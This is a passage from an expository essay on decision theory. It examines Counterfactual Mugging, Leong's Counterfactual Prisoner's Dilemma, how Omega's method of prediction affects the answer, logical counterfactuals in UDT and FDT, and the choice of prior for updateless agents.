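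The agent can therefore reach the $9,900 by two routes. It can keep counting the branch that did not happen, or it can update and treat its two choices as linked. The table gives the value of paying compared with refusing for each combination, with a fair coin:

| Agent | Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, after either result | Counterfactual Mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| updates, treats the choices as independent | −$100 | −$100 |
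| updates, treats the choices as fully linked | +$9,900 | −$100 |
| updateless, treats the choices as independent | +$4,950 | +$4,950 |
| updateless, treats the choices as fully linked | +$9,900 | +$4,950 |

Only the first kind of agent refuses to pay in the new game, so the game is an argument against that kind alone. The second kind pays and gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, but still refuses to pay Omega in Nesov's problem. Demski thought an agent could do both, since paying both times in the new game leaves it better off on either side of the coin than refusing both times.

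Leong conceded early in the exchange that paying in one problem doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other, but he still thought the example defeated Principle F, and with it the strongest objection to paying. The commenter replied that Principle F ignores whether a known fact depends on the agent's decision. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent in the city knows that the driver picked it up. If the driver predicts perfectly, supposing that the agent is in the city and refuses to pay means supposing that one decision procedure gives two answers to the same question. Counterfactual Mugging involves no such contradiction, because the coin can land tails whether or not the agent would pay.

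This suggests a weaker principle, under which the agent holds fixed only the known facts that do not depend on its decision. The agent should then pay the driver, since being in the city depends on being someone who pays. It can also pay in Leong's game, because the coin stays fixed while Omega's prediction varies. It should still refuse in Nesov's problem. An agent could adopt this principle for all its decisions, so Leong's charge of an unprincipled exception doesn't apply. The principle requires an account of which facts depend on a decision, but so does every theory that treats choices as outputs of a computation.

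Leong replied that the agent should leave out what it knows about how it decides. If it knew for certain that it always maximises utility, only one of its options would be consistent with that knowledge, and it would have nothing to compare that option with. He proposed erasing the knowledge that the two answers will match, so that the agent can also imagine paying if the coin lands one way and refusing if it lands the other. The commenter answered that functional decision theory is built on the idea that such answers rarely differ. We should still expect two copies of an agent in a prisoner's dilemma to choose alike if one is in a green room and the other in a blue room, and hearing "heads" rather than "tails" is the same kind of difference.

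Yudkowsky and Soares's formula is evaluated by supposing a particular output for one observation. Whoever draws the graph has to specify whether the output for the other observation also changes, so the formula alone does not settle the choice between the two.

### The asymmetric repair

After more thought, Leong accepted that the commenter was right. An agent can know that it will give the same answer on both sides without yet knowing which answer. The agent can then reasonably conclude that paying brings the $10,000.

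He suggested fixing the problem by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and still ask for $100 on heads. He argued that paying on heads would then no longer imply paying on tails, even for an agent that decides consistently, so the agent might have to consider its whole policy. With this change, paying in both cases yields $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, while refusing in both cases yields nothing.

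The repair makes the two requests different, but probably not different enough to break the link between the choices. An agent that updates now pays only if *a* − *b* exceeds 0.01 on heads and 0.02 on tails. Someone willing to give up $100 for a likely $10,000 is usually willing to give up $200 for it. If the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that its two answers match, paying on heads is still worth $8,900 more than refusing. The link fails only if the agent is one of the few that would pay $100 but not $200, or strongly suspects that it is.

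The test is harder when the two amounts differ much more. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and $9,000 on tails. Paying on both sides yields $9,900 on heads and $1,000 on tails, so it still beats refusing on both sides, however the coin lands. But an agent that updates on tails will now pay only if *a* − *b* exceeds 0.9. If it thinks the difference is only half that, it refuses on tails. When it hears "heads" and realises that it would have refused on tails, it refuses there too, so it gets nothing on either side. An updateless agent pays on both sides, for an average of $5,450, and doesn't need to estimate how closely its answers are linked.

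This version shows an advantage of choosing a policy as a whole, similar to the one that led Dai to correct his first rule. A defender of updating can still deny that the refuser has made a mistake. Omega has already made its prediction, and if that prediction is independent of the present choice, paying only loses money. Two strangers who defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma also do worse than two who cooperate, yet many decision theorists consider defecting rational. Schwarz goes further and calls FDT's advice to cooperate insane even when the other player is a twin. He would not consider the sure loss a reason to pay in any version of the game.

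### A threat in place of a reward

Leong later revised the game in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, where he admits that the original explained his point less well than he had hoped. He was responding to Scott Garrabrant's objection that arguments for expected utility assume an agent stops caring about worlds in which it observed something different. In the new version, Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have done on the other result, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains everything and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope, and if the prediction was "refuse", it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent.

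An agent that always pays loses $1, and one that always refuses loses $1 million. Refusing on one side of the coin saves $1 but causes a $1 million loss on the other side, so an agent that would refuse on both sides takes that loss however the coin lands.

One reader was not persuaded, arguing that his hypothetical other self does not exist and so cannot suffer, and that he himself is only the hypothetical other self of someone who never existed, so nobody punishes him either. Another reader explained that this is a mistake because, within the story, the prediction in the envelope is a real fact about the agent. The agent's way of deciding produced both the prediction and the refusal, so the damage is easy to foresee.

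That reply is correct, but it relies on the same link the earlier commenter appealed to. With the higher stakes, a weaker link is enough, since an agent that updates now has reason to pay if *a* − *b* exceeds one in a million. The refined version is therefore a more vivid warning against treating the choices as independent, but an even weaker argument for being updateless. The threat also complicates matters, because some people who would accept a reward refuse on principle to give in to extortion. Leong asks readers to assume that nobody will ever know and that refusing cannot discourage Omega.

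### Campolo's $10,000

Campolo raised a different objection in his 2020 exchange with Leong. He agreed that before the toss the best policy is to pay on both sides. But once Omega has announced heads, the agent could refuse to pay and still be someone who would have paid on tails. Omega would recognise this and give the agent $10,000, which is more than the $9,900 from paying on both sides. Campolo therefore thought that the same two intuitions conflict here as in Nesov's problem, and that calling the $9,900 guaranteed made no significant difference.

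Leong answered that this works only half the time if the agent commits to it before the toss. If the agent decides to refuse after seeing the coin, it would also have refused after seeing the other result, so it gets nothing. Campolo asked whether his answer was false, inadmissible or impossible. Leong did not say, and soon ended the discussion.

In the payoff table, an agent that pays only on tails does collect $10,000 without paying when the coin lands heads. But an agent cannot get this result by following the rule "refuse on the side I see, and be someone who would have paid on the other". To predict the agent's behaviour on tails, Omega has to work out what it would do on hearing "tails", and under the same rule it would refuse. An agent following Campolo's reasoning on both sides therefore refuses on both and receives $0. The agents that collect $10,000 without paying have some built-in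 difference between heads and tails, and before the toss they were as likely to lose $100.

One reader found a way to collect the full amount every time. If Omega imagined the coin toss so crudely that the coin visibly broke the laws of physics, the agent could tell that it was inside a counterfactual and pay only there. Leong replied by stipulating that the toss takes place out of sight.

Campolo's reading also reveals a gap in the slogan that we should judge policies. Let *h* be the weight that the agent gives to heads when it compares them. Paying on both sides is worth $9,900, and paying on tails only is worth

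$10,000*h* − $100(1 − *h*),

which is more than $9,900 when *h* exceeds about 0.99. An agent that updates on heads sets *h* to 1 and picks "pay on tails only", and after tails it picks the opposite policy. It evaluates whole policies, as Leong recommends, and still refuses every time. To get the $9,900 in this way, it must also judge them from a standpoint that gives real weight to the other result. Leong does argue for the earlier standpoint, on the ground that it is too late to affect the prediction once the coin is known. But someone who updates can agree that it is too late and conclude that the prediction should be left out of the decision.

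Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the two choices can differ. The commenter assumes they almost never do, since one decision procedure produces both. Campolo assumes the agent can make them differ even after it has heard the result. Leong's argument that the game is unlike one against a copy requires that the choices can differ, but against Campolo he insists that an agent who refuses on one side must refuse on the other. His two claims are compatible if the first is about which policies exist and the second is about what a single rule recommends when applied to both results. But the second claim gives the commenter most of the link between the choices that the objection requires. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the dispute about the ordinary game to the same issue. Cooperating is rational for a player who believes the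 other's choice will match, so a defence of cooperating has to justify that belief.

### From two muggings back to one

We can turn Leong's game into Nesov's by gradually lowering the reward on heads while leaving the reward on tails at $10,000. If the coin has come up heads, an agent that updates and considers its choices fully linked pays as long as the reward on heads is more than $100. At $50, it would lose $50 by paying, so it refuses. An updateless agent still pays on heads when the reward there is zero, because being willing to pay on heads earns it $10,000 on tails. At that point the game is Counterfactual Mugging with the labels swapped, except for a request on tails that neither agent has reason to grant.

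Leong's example gives an agent a strong reason not to both ignore payoffs in the other branch and treat its choice there as unconnected with its choice here. But an agent that treats the two choices as connected can still ignore those payoffs and do as well as an updateless agent in Leong's original game. To persuade it to pay Nesov's Omega, we would still need a reason for it to count a reward that can arrive only in a branch it knows did not happen.

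## Specifying how the predictor works

An agent that updates refuses to pay Omega because it is certain that the coin landed tails and that it can no longer get the $10,000. Whether it should be so certain may depend on how Omega makes its prediction. Nesov says only that Omega can work out what the agent would do. Omega might run a copy of the agent, study its brain, or prove a theorem about its source code. Some LessWrong readers argue that the agent should give the same answer whichever method Omega uses, because the payoffs are the same. Others reply that the method determines what the agent's choice can affect.

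### How accurate Omega has to be

Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability *q*, both for agents who would pay and for agents who would refuse. On heads, a payer then gets the $10,000 with probability *q*, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *q*. Before the toss,

value of paying = 0.5 × $10,000*q* − 0.5 × $100

value of refusing = 0.5 × $10,000(1 − *q*)

Paying is better when $10,000(2*q* − 1) is more than $100, so *q* must exceed 0.505. At 0.505, both policies are worth $2,475. At 0.9, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500. Omega needs to predict only slightly better than a coin toss because the reward is a hundred times the price. With a reward of $200, *q* would have to exceed 0.75, and with a reward of $101, about 0.995.

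Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that problems of this kind need a perfect predictor. Their example is an artificial agent whose programmers know its workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

Paying has a higher expected value than refusing only if the probability that Omega predicts "pay" is more than 0.01 higher for a payer than for a refuser. A high success rate doesn't guarantee this. If 95% of people pay, an Omega that predicts "pay" for everyone is right 95% of the time. But it would give the agent $10,000 on heads whatever the agent was disposed to do, so paying loses $50 on average.

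Even that gap may not be enough if Omega bases its prediction on the wrong evidence. Campolo notes that people sometimes predict each other from facial expressions, and that a poker face can defeat them. An agent who looks like a payer to this Omega but would refuse expects $5,000, which is $50 more than a real payer expects. Across the population, payers would still collect more often than refusers. But someone who already looks like a payer gains nothing by paying, unless their face reflects the decision to pay.

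### When Omega runs a copy of the agent

Suppose instead that on heads Omega runs a copy of the agent, tells it that the coin landed tails, and sees whether it pays. As with the two white rooms, an agent that hears the request then cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the copy. Only the copy hears it on heads and only the real agent on tails, so it is natural for the agent to assign even odds to being either one.

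At these odds, the expected value of paying is again $4,950, even for an agent that has updated on everything it has heard. This calculation can be used in CDT because a copy that pays causes Omega to give the real agent the $10,000.

The argument requires the copy to care about the real agent's money, since the copy never receives any. A LessWrong commenter defended this by saying that wanting what is best for oneself means wanting what is best for anyone with one's identity. Another replied that continuity mattered to him, and that he would not agree to be thrown into the sun and then perfectly simulated. If the agent wants money only for whoever is making the choice, the copy gains nothing by paying, so paying is worth −$50 at even odds.

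If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, the agent is unsure how the coin landed, and its choice has a causal effect on the prediction. A case from the same discussion separates these two effects. In it, Omega predicts without running a copy, but if the coin lands heads, the agent's penniless friend Bill creates one and has it hear a perfect imitation of Omega's request. The agent again thinks it is as likely to be the copy as the original, but nothing the copy does can influence Omega.

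A CDT agent therefore values paying at −$50 and refuses. An EDT agent reasons that if it is Bill's copy and pays, the real agent would have paid too and Omega will have predicted this, so it values paying at $4,950. Uncertainty about the coin is enough to make an EDT agent pay, while a CDT agent pays only if Omega's prediction also comes from the copy's choice.

### Counting the copies

A fallible Omega can also predict by running copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right 75% of the time because she simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses at random. We can model an Omega that is right with probability *q* in the same way. When the coin lands heads, it runs a copy with probability 2*q* − 1 and otherwise guesses at random.

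The odds that the agent is the copy rather than the real agent are then 2*q* − 1 to 1, so CDT recommends paying when (2*q* − 1) × $10,000 exceeds $100, which gives the same threshold as before, *q* = 0.505. At 75% accuracy, the agent thinks it has a one-third chance of being the copy and values paying at about $3,267.

The probabilities are more controversial if Omega runs the simulated copy before the toss, regardless of how the coin will land. On heads only the copy hears the request, while on tails the real agent hears it too. *Halfing* assigns 1/2 to heads and divides the other half equally between the two possibilities on tails. *Thirding*, the self-indication assumption that Beauty used in the sleeping case, assigns 1/3 to each of the three possibilities.

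With Nesov's amounts, a CDT agent pays either way. But suppose the reward is only $60. Before the toss, paying $100 for an equal chance of $60 loses $20 on average. An agent that uses thirding values it at

1/3 × $60 − 1/3 × $100 = −$13.33

and refuses. An agent that uses halfing values it at

1/2 × $60 − 1/4 × $100 = $5

and pays. It discounts the payment because, on tails, it thinks it might be a copy whose choice makes no difference.

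Thirding can go wrong too if the agent is careless about what each copy achieves. In an example from LessWrong, Omega asks for $101 on tails and offers only $100 on heads, but on heads it runs two copies. Before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. Since two copies hear the request on heads and one real agent hears it on tails, the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it is a copy. If it credits each copy with the whole reward, it calculates

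2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33

and pays. In a thousand such games it would expect to lose $500.

If Omega picks one copy at random and bases the reward on that copy's choice, the obvious repair is to give each copy credit for half the reward, since there is only one reward to win. The sum becomes 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101, or about −$0.33, and the agent correctly refuses. Halving the credit is right only under that rule. If Omega instead pays only when both copies pay, and the other copy is going to pay, then each copy's choice determines whether the whole $100 is won.

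### When beliefs about copies lead to the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent with suitable beliefs about which copy it might be can always arrive at the policy that was best ex ante. They allow the agent to randomise, and call a policy *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to deviate from it now. They build on work by Piccione and Rubinstein and by Oesterheld and Conitzer on agents whose only link to the rest of the world is through exact copies. If such agents use thirding, a policy is ratifiable exactly when its ex ante value has a zero or negative rate of change as the policy begins to shift towards any one action.

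The best policy always passes this test, because no shift can improve on it. But a bad policy can pass as well. If a policy that randomises is worse than all those near it, for example, the rate of change there is zero. We can see this by applying the test to the two-copy game. Let *p* be the probability of paying, and suppose that the copies randomise independently:

| Omega gives $100 on heads if | Ex ante value in dollars | Ratifiable values of *p* |
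|---|---|---|
| a copy chosen at random pays | −0.5*p* | 0 |
| both copies pay | 50*p*² − 50.5*p* | 0, 0.505 and 1 |
| at least one copy pays | 49.5*p* − 50*p*² | 0.495 |

The description "Omega runs two copies" fits all three games. In the middle row, refusing is ratifiable and is the best policy, but always paying is ratifiable too. An agent that expects to pay also expects the other copy to pay, so the calculation that gave $33 is correct for a change in its own choice alone. Paying with probability 0.505 is also ratifiable, although it is the worst policy and loses $12.75 on average. In the last row, the agent does best by paying about half the time and gains $12.25, because two independent tries on heads make it likely that at least one copy pays.

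The same thing happens in an example from Cooper and colleagues, where a bank robber must decide whether to testify against a twin who reasons much as she does. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is roughly the best policy and cooperating with probability 0.36 is roughly the worst, yet both are ratifiable.

Their main results extend the test to predictors that don't literally run copies. In each case the conditions concern how the prediction varies as the agent's policy changes:

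- If Omega predicts as though it had looked at a fixed number of independent samples of the agent's actions, the best policies are among the ratifiable ones.
- If the prediction varies continuously with the policy, we can approximate Omega ever more closely by predictors that use samples. Some sequence of ratifiable policies for these approximations then approaches the set of best policies.
- If the prediction varies smoothly enough to have a derivative, the best policies are ratifiable under a rule that they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It requires no simulations. The agent gives more credence to being a part of the world, such as a prediction, if that part responds more strongly to small changes in its policy.

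All of this assumes that different copies and predictions randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that we cannot drop this assumption. They also prove that the approach fails in some problems where the prediction jumps, because no reasonable beliefs make the uniquely best policy ratifiable. Roughly, they call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, thinks that its choice makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to situations that cannot occur.

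Suppose Omega rewards any agent that is at least 50% likely to pay, so that the reward jumps from nothing to $10,000 at that threshold. The best policy is then to pay with probability exactly 0.5, for an ex ante value of $4,975. A CDT agent will randomise like this only if it is indifferent between paying and refusing. Beliefs that make it indifferent at a price of $100 will not do so at $200, though the best policy is the same at both prices. Cooper and colleagues do not let an agent's beliefs about where it is depend on the payoffs, so the agent cannot follow the best policy in both cases. The jump would disappear if Omega instead gave the agent a share of the $10,000 equal to its probability of paying. Paying with probability *p* would then be worth $4,950*p*, so the agent should always pay.

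Someone who refuses to pay can accept all these theorems. The theorems take as given how the prediction varies with the policy, and they evaluate policies by conditioning on them, as EDT does. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA, a CDT agent will see no causal benefit in committing itself at any time after birth. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, even a prediction in the predictor's mind. But an agent that finds it absurd that it might be a prediction can still be certain that the coin landed tails.

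### When Omega does not run a copy

Suppose Omega reads the agent's source code and proves what the agent will do, without running anything that could believe it was the agent. UDT and FDT still recommend paying, because under both theories the agent's choice determines the payment on tails and the prediction on heads. In the simulation argument, the agent controls only one of these and doesn't know which.

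To compare its options, the agent therefore needs logical counterfactuals, which describe what would follow if its program returned "pay" and what would follow if it returned "refuse". One of these suppositions is mathematically false, since a deterministic program returns only one answer to a given input. Philosophers call a conditional whose premise is impossible a *counterpossible*.

Ordinary conditional probability does not help much. If the agent is certain to refuse, the probability of anything given that it pays is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding a little randomness, and find that it can introduce misleading correlations. In their example, an agent takes the best action only if a cosmic ray disturbs its hardware. Suppose such an agent faces Omega. Its program always refuses, so it pays only when a cosmic ray flips a bit. Omega has read the program and predicts "refuse".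 Given that the agent pays, a ray has almost certainly hit it, but Omega's prediction is still "refuse". Before the coin toss, paying therefore looks like an expected loss of $50, so the agent goes on refusing, even though a program that always paid would have an expected value of $4,950.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that some counterpossibles seem easy to assess. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and much Internet encryption relies on this. We can describe how that encryption would fail if the belief were false, and the description would still make sense if someone proved the belief true. But in classical logic everything follows from a falsehood, so formally the description is no more valid than any other.

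Soares and Fallenstein first try to make counterpossibles precise with a graph that has a node for the agent's algorithm, as TDT and FDT do. Someone must first find the algorithm in the physical world, even if Omega's file is in another programming language or deliberately obscured. They must also decide what else changes when the node changes. If Omega's method is "do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise", the link is easy to see. It is much less clear what should happen if Omega never refers to the agent's program and works from a rough model of how such agents behave. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general rule for how a change in one logical fact should affect others.

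### How a true conditional can mislead

Their second attempt does not use the graph. The agent has a mathematical description of itself and of the world, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the program returns action A, the outcome is O". It goes through the outcomes from best to worst, trying every action for each, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent can prove that cooperating leads to mutual cooperation, and it finds no proof of a better outcome.

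The weakness is that in classical logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose we use the procedure to advise a simple machine that always pays Omega. We score each case by its average over the two sides of the coin, which gives four conceivable scores. A machine that refuses but that Omega takes for a payer gets $5,000, a correctly predicted payer $4,950, a correctly predicted refuser $0, and a payer that Omega takes for a refuser −$50. The search then goes as follows:

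1. It starts with $5,000 and looks for a proof of "if the machine pays, it gets $5,000". There is none, because the machine does pay and gets $4,950.
2. It looks for a proof of "if the machine refuses, it gets $5,000". The machine's code shows that it never refuses, so the first part is false and the whole statement is provable.
3. It recommends refusing.

The statement in the second step is vacuously true, so it gives no information about a machine that refuses. Omega would recognise such a machine and give it nothing. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example with three actions, in which the procedure recommends the middle option to a machine that always picks the lowest, even though the highest is available.

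The procedure does better when the program it analyzes is itself. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that it doesn't pay. Then there would also be a proof that "if it pays, it gets $5,000". The procedure would find this second proof in the first step of its search and pay, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, there is no proof that the procedure doesn't pay. Soares and Fallenstein report that the procedure gets the best outcome that is provably attainable, but only if it can determine whether a proof exists for every statement, which no real computer can do.

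A more limited searcher, which acts on the first proof it finds, can refuse to pay because it has found a proof that paying would ruin it. The conditional "if I pay, I will be ruined" is then true because the agent doesn't pay. Even the ideal searcher may have no proof to find if Omega is also searching for proofs about the agent, or if the outcome depends on chance.

Wei Dai's UDT leaves this task to *M*, the agent's "mathematical intuition". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai recommends paying, assuming that *M* finds a strong enough link between the agent's output and Omega's prediction. The formula McAllister gives for the corrected theory doesn't include a method for calculating *M*. Suppose *M* gives Omega a 60% chance of predicting "pay" if the agent's policy is to pay, and a 59.5% chance if its policy is to refuse. Paying then raises the expected reward by $25 but costs $50 on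 average, so an agent that follows UDT perfectly will refuse.

Interpreting *M* as the probability that an "if" statement is true, as some LessWrong readers have, can leave the agent with no way to choose between "if I pay, Omega rewards me" and "if I pay, Omega gives me nothing." If the agent is 99% sure that it will refuse, both statements have a probability of at least 0.99.

### Schwarz's objections and some alternatives

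FDT has the same gap. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never define the supposition, and gives reasons to doubt that a definition will be easy to find. Mathematicians reason from impossible assumptions only to derive a contradiction and reject them. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, every statement would follow from them, including absurd ones about Omega's prediction.

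The agent could avoid this by not drawing every conclusion, but then its probabilities would probably be incoherent. It presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while it supposes that its program returns "pay". If the program actually returns "refuse", elementary arithmetic entails that the supposition is false, so the agent assigns probability 1 to two claims that cannot both be true. Schwarz notes that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a standard mathematical foundation for causal decision theory also works for their theory.

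He also asks whether we may keep FDT's answer to one problem fixed when we suppose that its answer to another is different. The supposition also applies to everyone who has ever followed FDT. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's answer were not to have children, the man would probably not exist. Since he values existing, even miserably, under FDT he should have children.

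Schwarz asks why the agent could not simply suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays. This suggests a solution, because the supposition is false for an agent who refuses but not impossible. A later proposal spells out a similar idea for programs. An agent that considers acting differently should suppose that its source code was different all along, and that Omega therefore read different code. The agent then doesn't have to suppose that a fixed program returns something it does not return.

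Critics worry that the most likely world in which the agent has different code may also differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose a program has learned over many rounds that going left earns $10 and going right earns $5. A program that goes right despite this experience most likely exists in a strange world, perhaps one where going right usually earns $100. The agent might then go right for a reward that its own world does not offer. Defenders reply that it is even stranger to imagine the same money-maximising program choosing the smaller amount.

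We could require the smallest change, replacing the program with one that differs only in its answer to Omega's request. We would then have to decide when the replacement took place. If it came before Omega read the code, the prediction changes with the choice and paying is worth $4,950 ex ante. If it came afterwards, the prediction stays fixed and paying loses $50, as in the version of Dai's program with a fixed copy inside the predictor. This makes the supposition possible, but choosing the time of the replacement reopens the disagreement between CDT and its rivals.

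### When the agent sees the prediction

Campolo raises a different doubt about perfect prediction. In Campolo's example, a perfect predictor writes down whether a person will choose M or N and shows them the prediction. The person then chooses the other letter. It seems easy to be someone who does this, yet whichever letter the predictor writes will be wrong. Campolo thinks announcing probabilities instead would not help, because the person could respond contrarily to those too.

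Leong replied that the predictor can still know everything about how the person will behave. It knows that the person will choose N if it writes M, that they will choose M if it writes N, and what they would do if given a blank sheet. It just cannot write down the person's choice without changing it. Campolo's case limits what a predictor can truthfully announce, but does not settle how much it can know.

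The standard form of Counterfactual Mugging stays within that limit. On tails, Omega asks for the money without announcing a prediction. On heads, it only has to predict how the agent would respond to that request, so a contrarian has no announced prediction to contradict. The difficulty would return if Omega added, "and I predict that you will pay". A contrarian would then refuse, and would pay if Omega predicted refusal instead, so an honest and accurate Omega could not make either announcement to a contrarian. The reward on heads would also be undefined until someone specified which announcement the imagined request included.

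Campolo suspects that the problem might arise even when Omega says nothing, because an agent can learn about the prediction by watching itself deliberate. Suppose the agent notices that it is about to pay, infers that Omega would have predicted this, and decides that it can safely keep its $100. If Omega follows the whole deliberation, it will have predicted that the agent refuses. The agent can exploit Omega if Omega looks only at the agent's first inclination and so predicts that it pays.

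## Choosing the beliefs from which the policy is judged

Whatever method Omega uses, an updateless agent needs a prior probability for heads before it can work out what its policies are worth. With Nesov's payoffs, this probability, *r*, has to exceed the 1/101 threshold for paying to be the better policy:

| Prior probability of heads | Value of paying | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 | pay |
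| 0.1 | $910 | pay |
| 0.01 | $1 | pay, barely |
| 0.005 | −$49.50 | refuse |
| 0 | −$100 | refuse |

The bottom row describes an agent whose prior already contains the result of the toss. Under UDT, this agent refuses to pay. Two agents with different priors can therefore both follow UDT correctly and make opposite choices when they meet the same Omega after the same toss.

Demski, in *Coherent Care*, calls the need for a prior "a real cost of UDT". CDT and EDT use the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice, which the problem description normally supplies. UDT also needs the agent's earlier beliefs, which the agent has to supply itself.

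### What the root of the tree stands for

As Campolo pointed out, the root of the decision tree, from which the agent judges its policies, could represent several different moments. The choice of moment can change which policy the agent judges best. Suppose Omega tosses the coin at noon. An engineer who watched the toss finishes building the agent at one o'clock. At two, Omega announces tails and asks for the money. The agent thinks it over and adopts UDT at three.

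| The root stands for | Probability of heads there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the moment before the toss | 0.5 | pay |
| the agent's creation, if the engineer built in the result | 0 | refuse |
| the agent's creation, if the engineer left it out | 0.5 | pay |
| the moment when the agent adopts UDT | 0 | refuse |

The recommendation to pay in the top row rests on a belief that this agent never held, because it did not exist before noon. Nesov's agent existed then, but it had not heard of Omega, so it had no opinion about the toss either. In both cases someone has to reconstruct the 0.5 by asking what the agent would have believed if it had considered the toss.

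Campolo is also unsure why there should be exactly two levels, policies and actions. If choosing a policy is the real decision, the agent might equally choose the procedure by which it chooses policies, which would move the real decision back another step. Leong thought one would ideally follow something like UDT from the beginning of time. Since people are not born knowing UDT, he would treat their early decisions as independent of it. This settles which decisions the policy covers, but not which probabilities to use in judging it.

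### Where the 0.5 comes from

MBlume raised the question on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), published the same year as Nesov's post. MBlume accepts that one should pay but asks where the 0.5 in the expected utility calculation comes from. The answer looks easy with a fair coin, so MBlume replaces the coin with an urn that holds one marble. If the marble is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units of utility, provided the agent would have paid if it had been blue. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000. The agent has studied the urn for years, and its estimate of the probabilities has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the colour without the agent's knowledge, and Omega now shows the agent a plot of the prices.

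With equal stakes, the expected value of paying is 2,000*r* − 1,000, where *r* is now the probability of red, so the threshold rises from 1/101 to 1/2. If the agent's estimate of *r* was 0.6 at age twenty and 0.45 at thirty, paying has an expected gain of 200 by the earlier estimate and an expected loss of 100 by the later one. With Nesov's unequal payoffs, paying has a positive expected value by either estimate, because both are above 1/101.

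One reader thought the agent should obviously use its current probability, which already takes its past estimates into account. But Omega has just announced that the marble is blue, so the probability of red is now zero, and using it would mean updating after all. Another reader said the agent needs the probability of each result given that the toss took place, rather than given the situation in which it is asking. This reader called that an alien question about probability and compared it to the problem of hindsight bias in the law. A further comment was that MBlume had not derived the verdict from a general theory, and had only compared the two decisions and kept the one an agent would still endorse on reflection.

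UDT does answer part of the question. Suppose the market closes at 0.8, and the marble really is red in 80% of the cases where it closes there. Suppose also that if the marble is red, Omega predicts what the agent would do if it were told "blue" and shown this same price. The agent's answer then matters only in cases where the market closes at 0.8, and four in five of those are red. Paying is worth

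0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600,

so the agent pays, and at a closing price of 0.2 it would refuse. It uses the price without using Omega's announcement. Conditioning on the price removes only cases that the answer does not affect, whereas conditioning on the colour would remove the red cases, which it does affect.

This depends on the story's details. If Omega's imagined request includes no plot, an agent that sees one knows its answer cannot earn anything, so it should refuse. The agent also needs an earlier opinion about how reliable such markets are, and we would still have to explain where the probabilities in that opinion come from.

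Demski makes a similar point about Nesov's problem, in which Omega reports that the coin landed tails. To apply UDT, one has to build a prior in which heads was still possible. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* calls this step from story to prior "extremely important and worth studying".

### A predictor that rewards refusing

The prior also has to cover rival predictors such as Nomega, which rewards those who would refuse to pay Omega. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a box that contains Nomega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, with *p* written on the lid. An agent that commits itself before opening the box should pay Omega only if *p* is below about 0.331. Another commenter assumed that Omega asks for one tenth of the reward instead of one hundredth, and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 0.310.

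Yudkowsky pointed out that Nomega's question is ambiguous. It could mean what the agent would do if it knew about Nomega, or what it would do if it didn't. An agent that has never heard of Nomega has no reason to refuse Omega, so under the second interpretation the agent gets nothing from Nomega, whatever it would have decided after reading the lid.

The longer dispute was over whether Nomega should count once Omega has appeared. One commenter argued that it should not, because by then the probability of Omega is close to 1 and that of Nomega is still close to 0. A critic replied that this is updating, which UDT was supposed to avoid. Nomega counts if the agent judges from before it knew which predictor it would meet. Judging from what it knows now would let the agent ignore Nomega, but it would also have to ignore the possibility that the coin landed heads, and then paying just loses $100.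 The defender of UDT answered that a request from Omega is much more probable beforehand than a request from Omega with Nomega watching, and that a "Metanomega", which rewards payers, is about as likely as Nomega.

We can check this answer by giving each predictor its own prior probability: *o* for Omega, *n* for Nomega and *m* for Metanomega. Paying is better when

$4,950*o* + $10,000*m* exceeds $10,000*n*,

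that is, when *n* − *m* is less than 0.495*o*. If *n* equals *m*, the two cancel and the agent pays, as the defender said. But it isn't enough for Nomega to be very unlikely, because Omega was very unlikely too. If *o* is one in a million, the agent refuses as soon as Nomega is one in a million more likely than Metanomega. Omega's arrival doesn't help, since the agent's answer to Omega also determines what it gets in the cases where Nomega comes instead. These are cases that an updateless agent may not drop.

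The critic has a point. The agent can get an expected value of $4,950 for paying by judging the policy as if it knew that it faces Omega but not how the coin landed. But it learned both facts in the same conversation, and UDT has no rule that puts one in the prior and leaves the other out.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

Few people had considered Nomega before that comment appeared. An agent can't assign a prior probability to something it has never conceived, and in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when such a possibility occurs to it. They worry that AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, without having thought of everything relevant.

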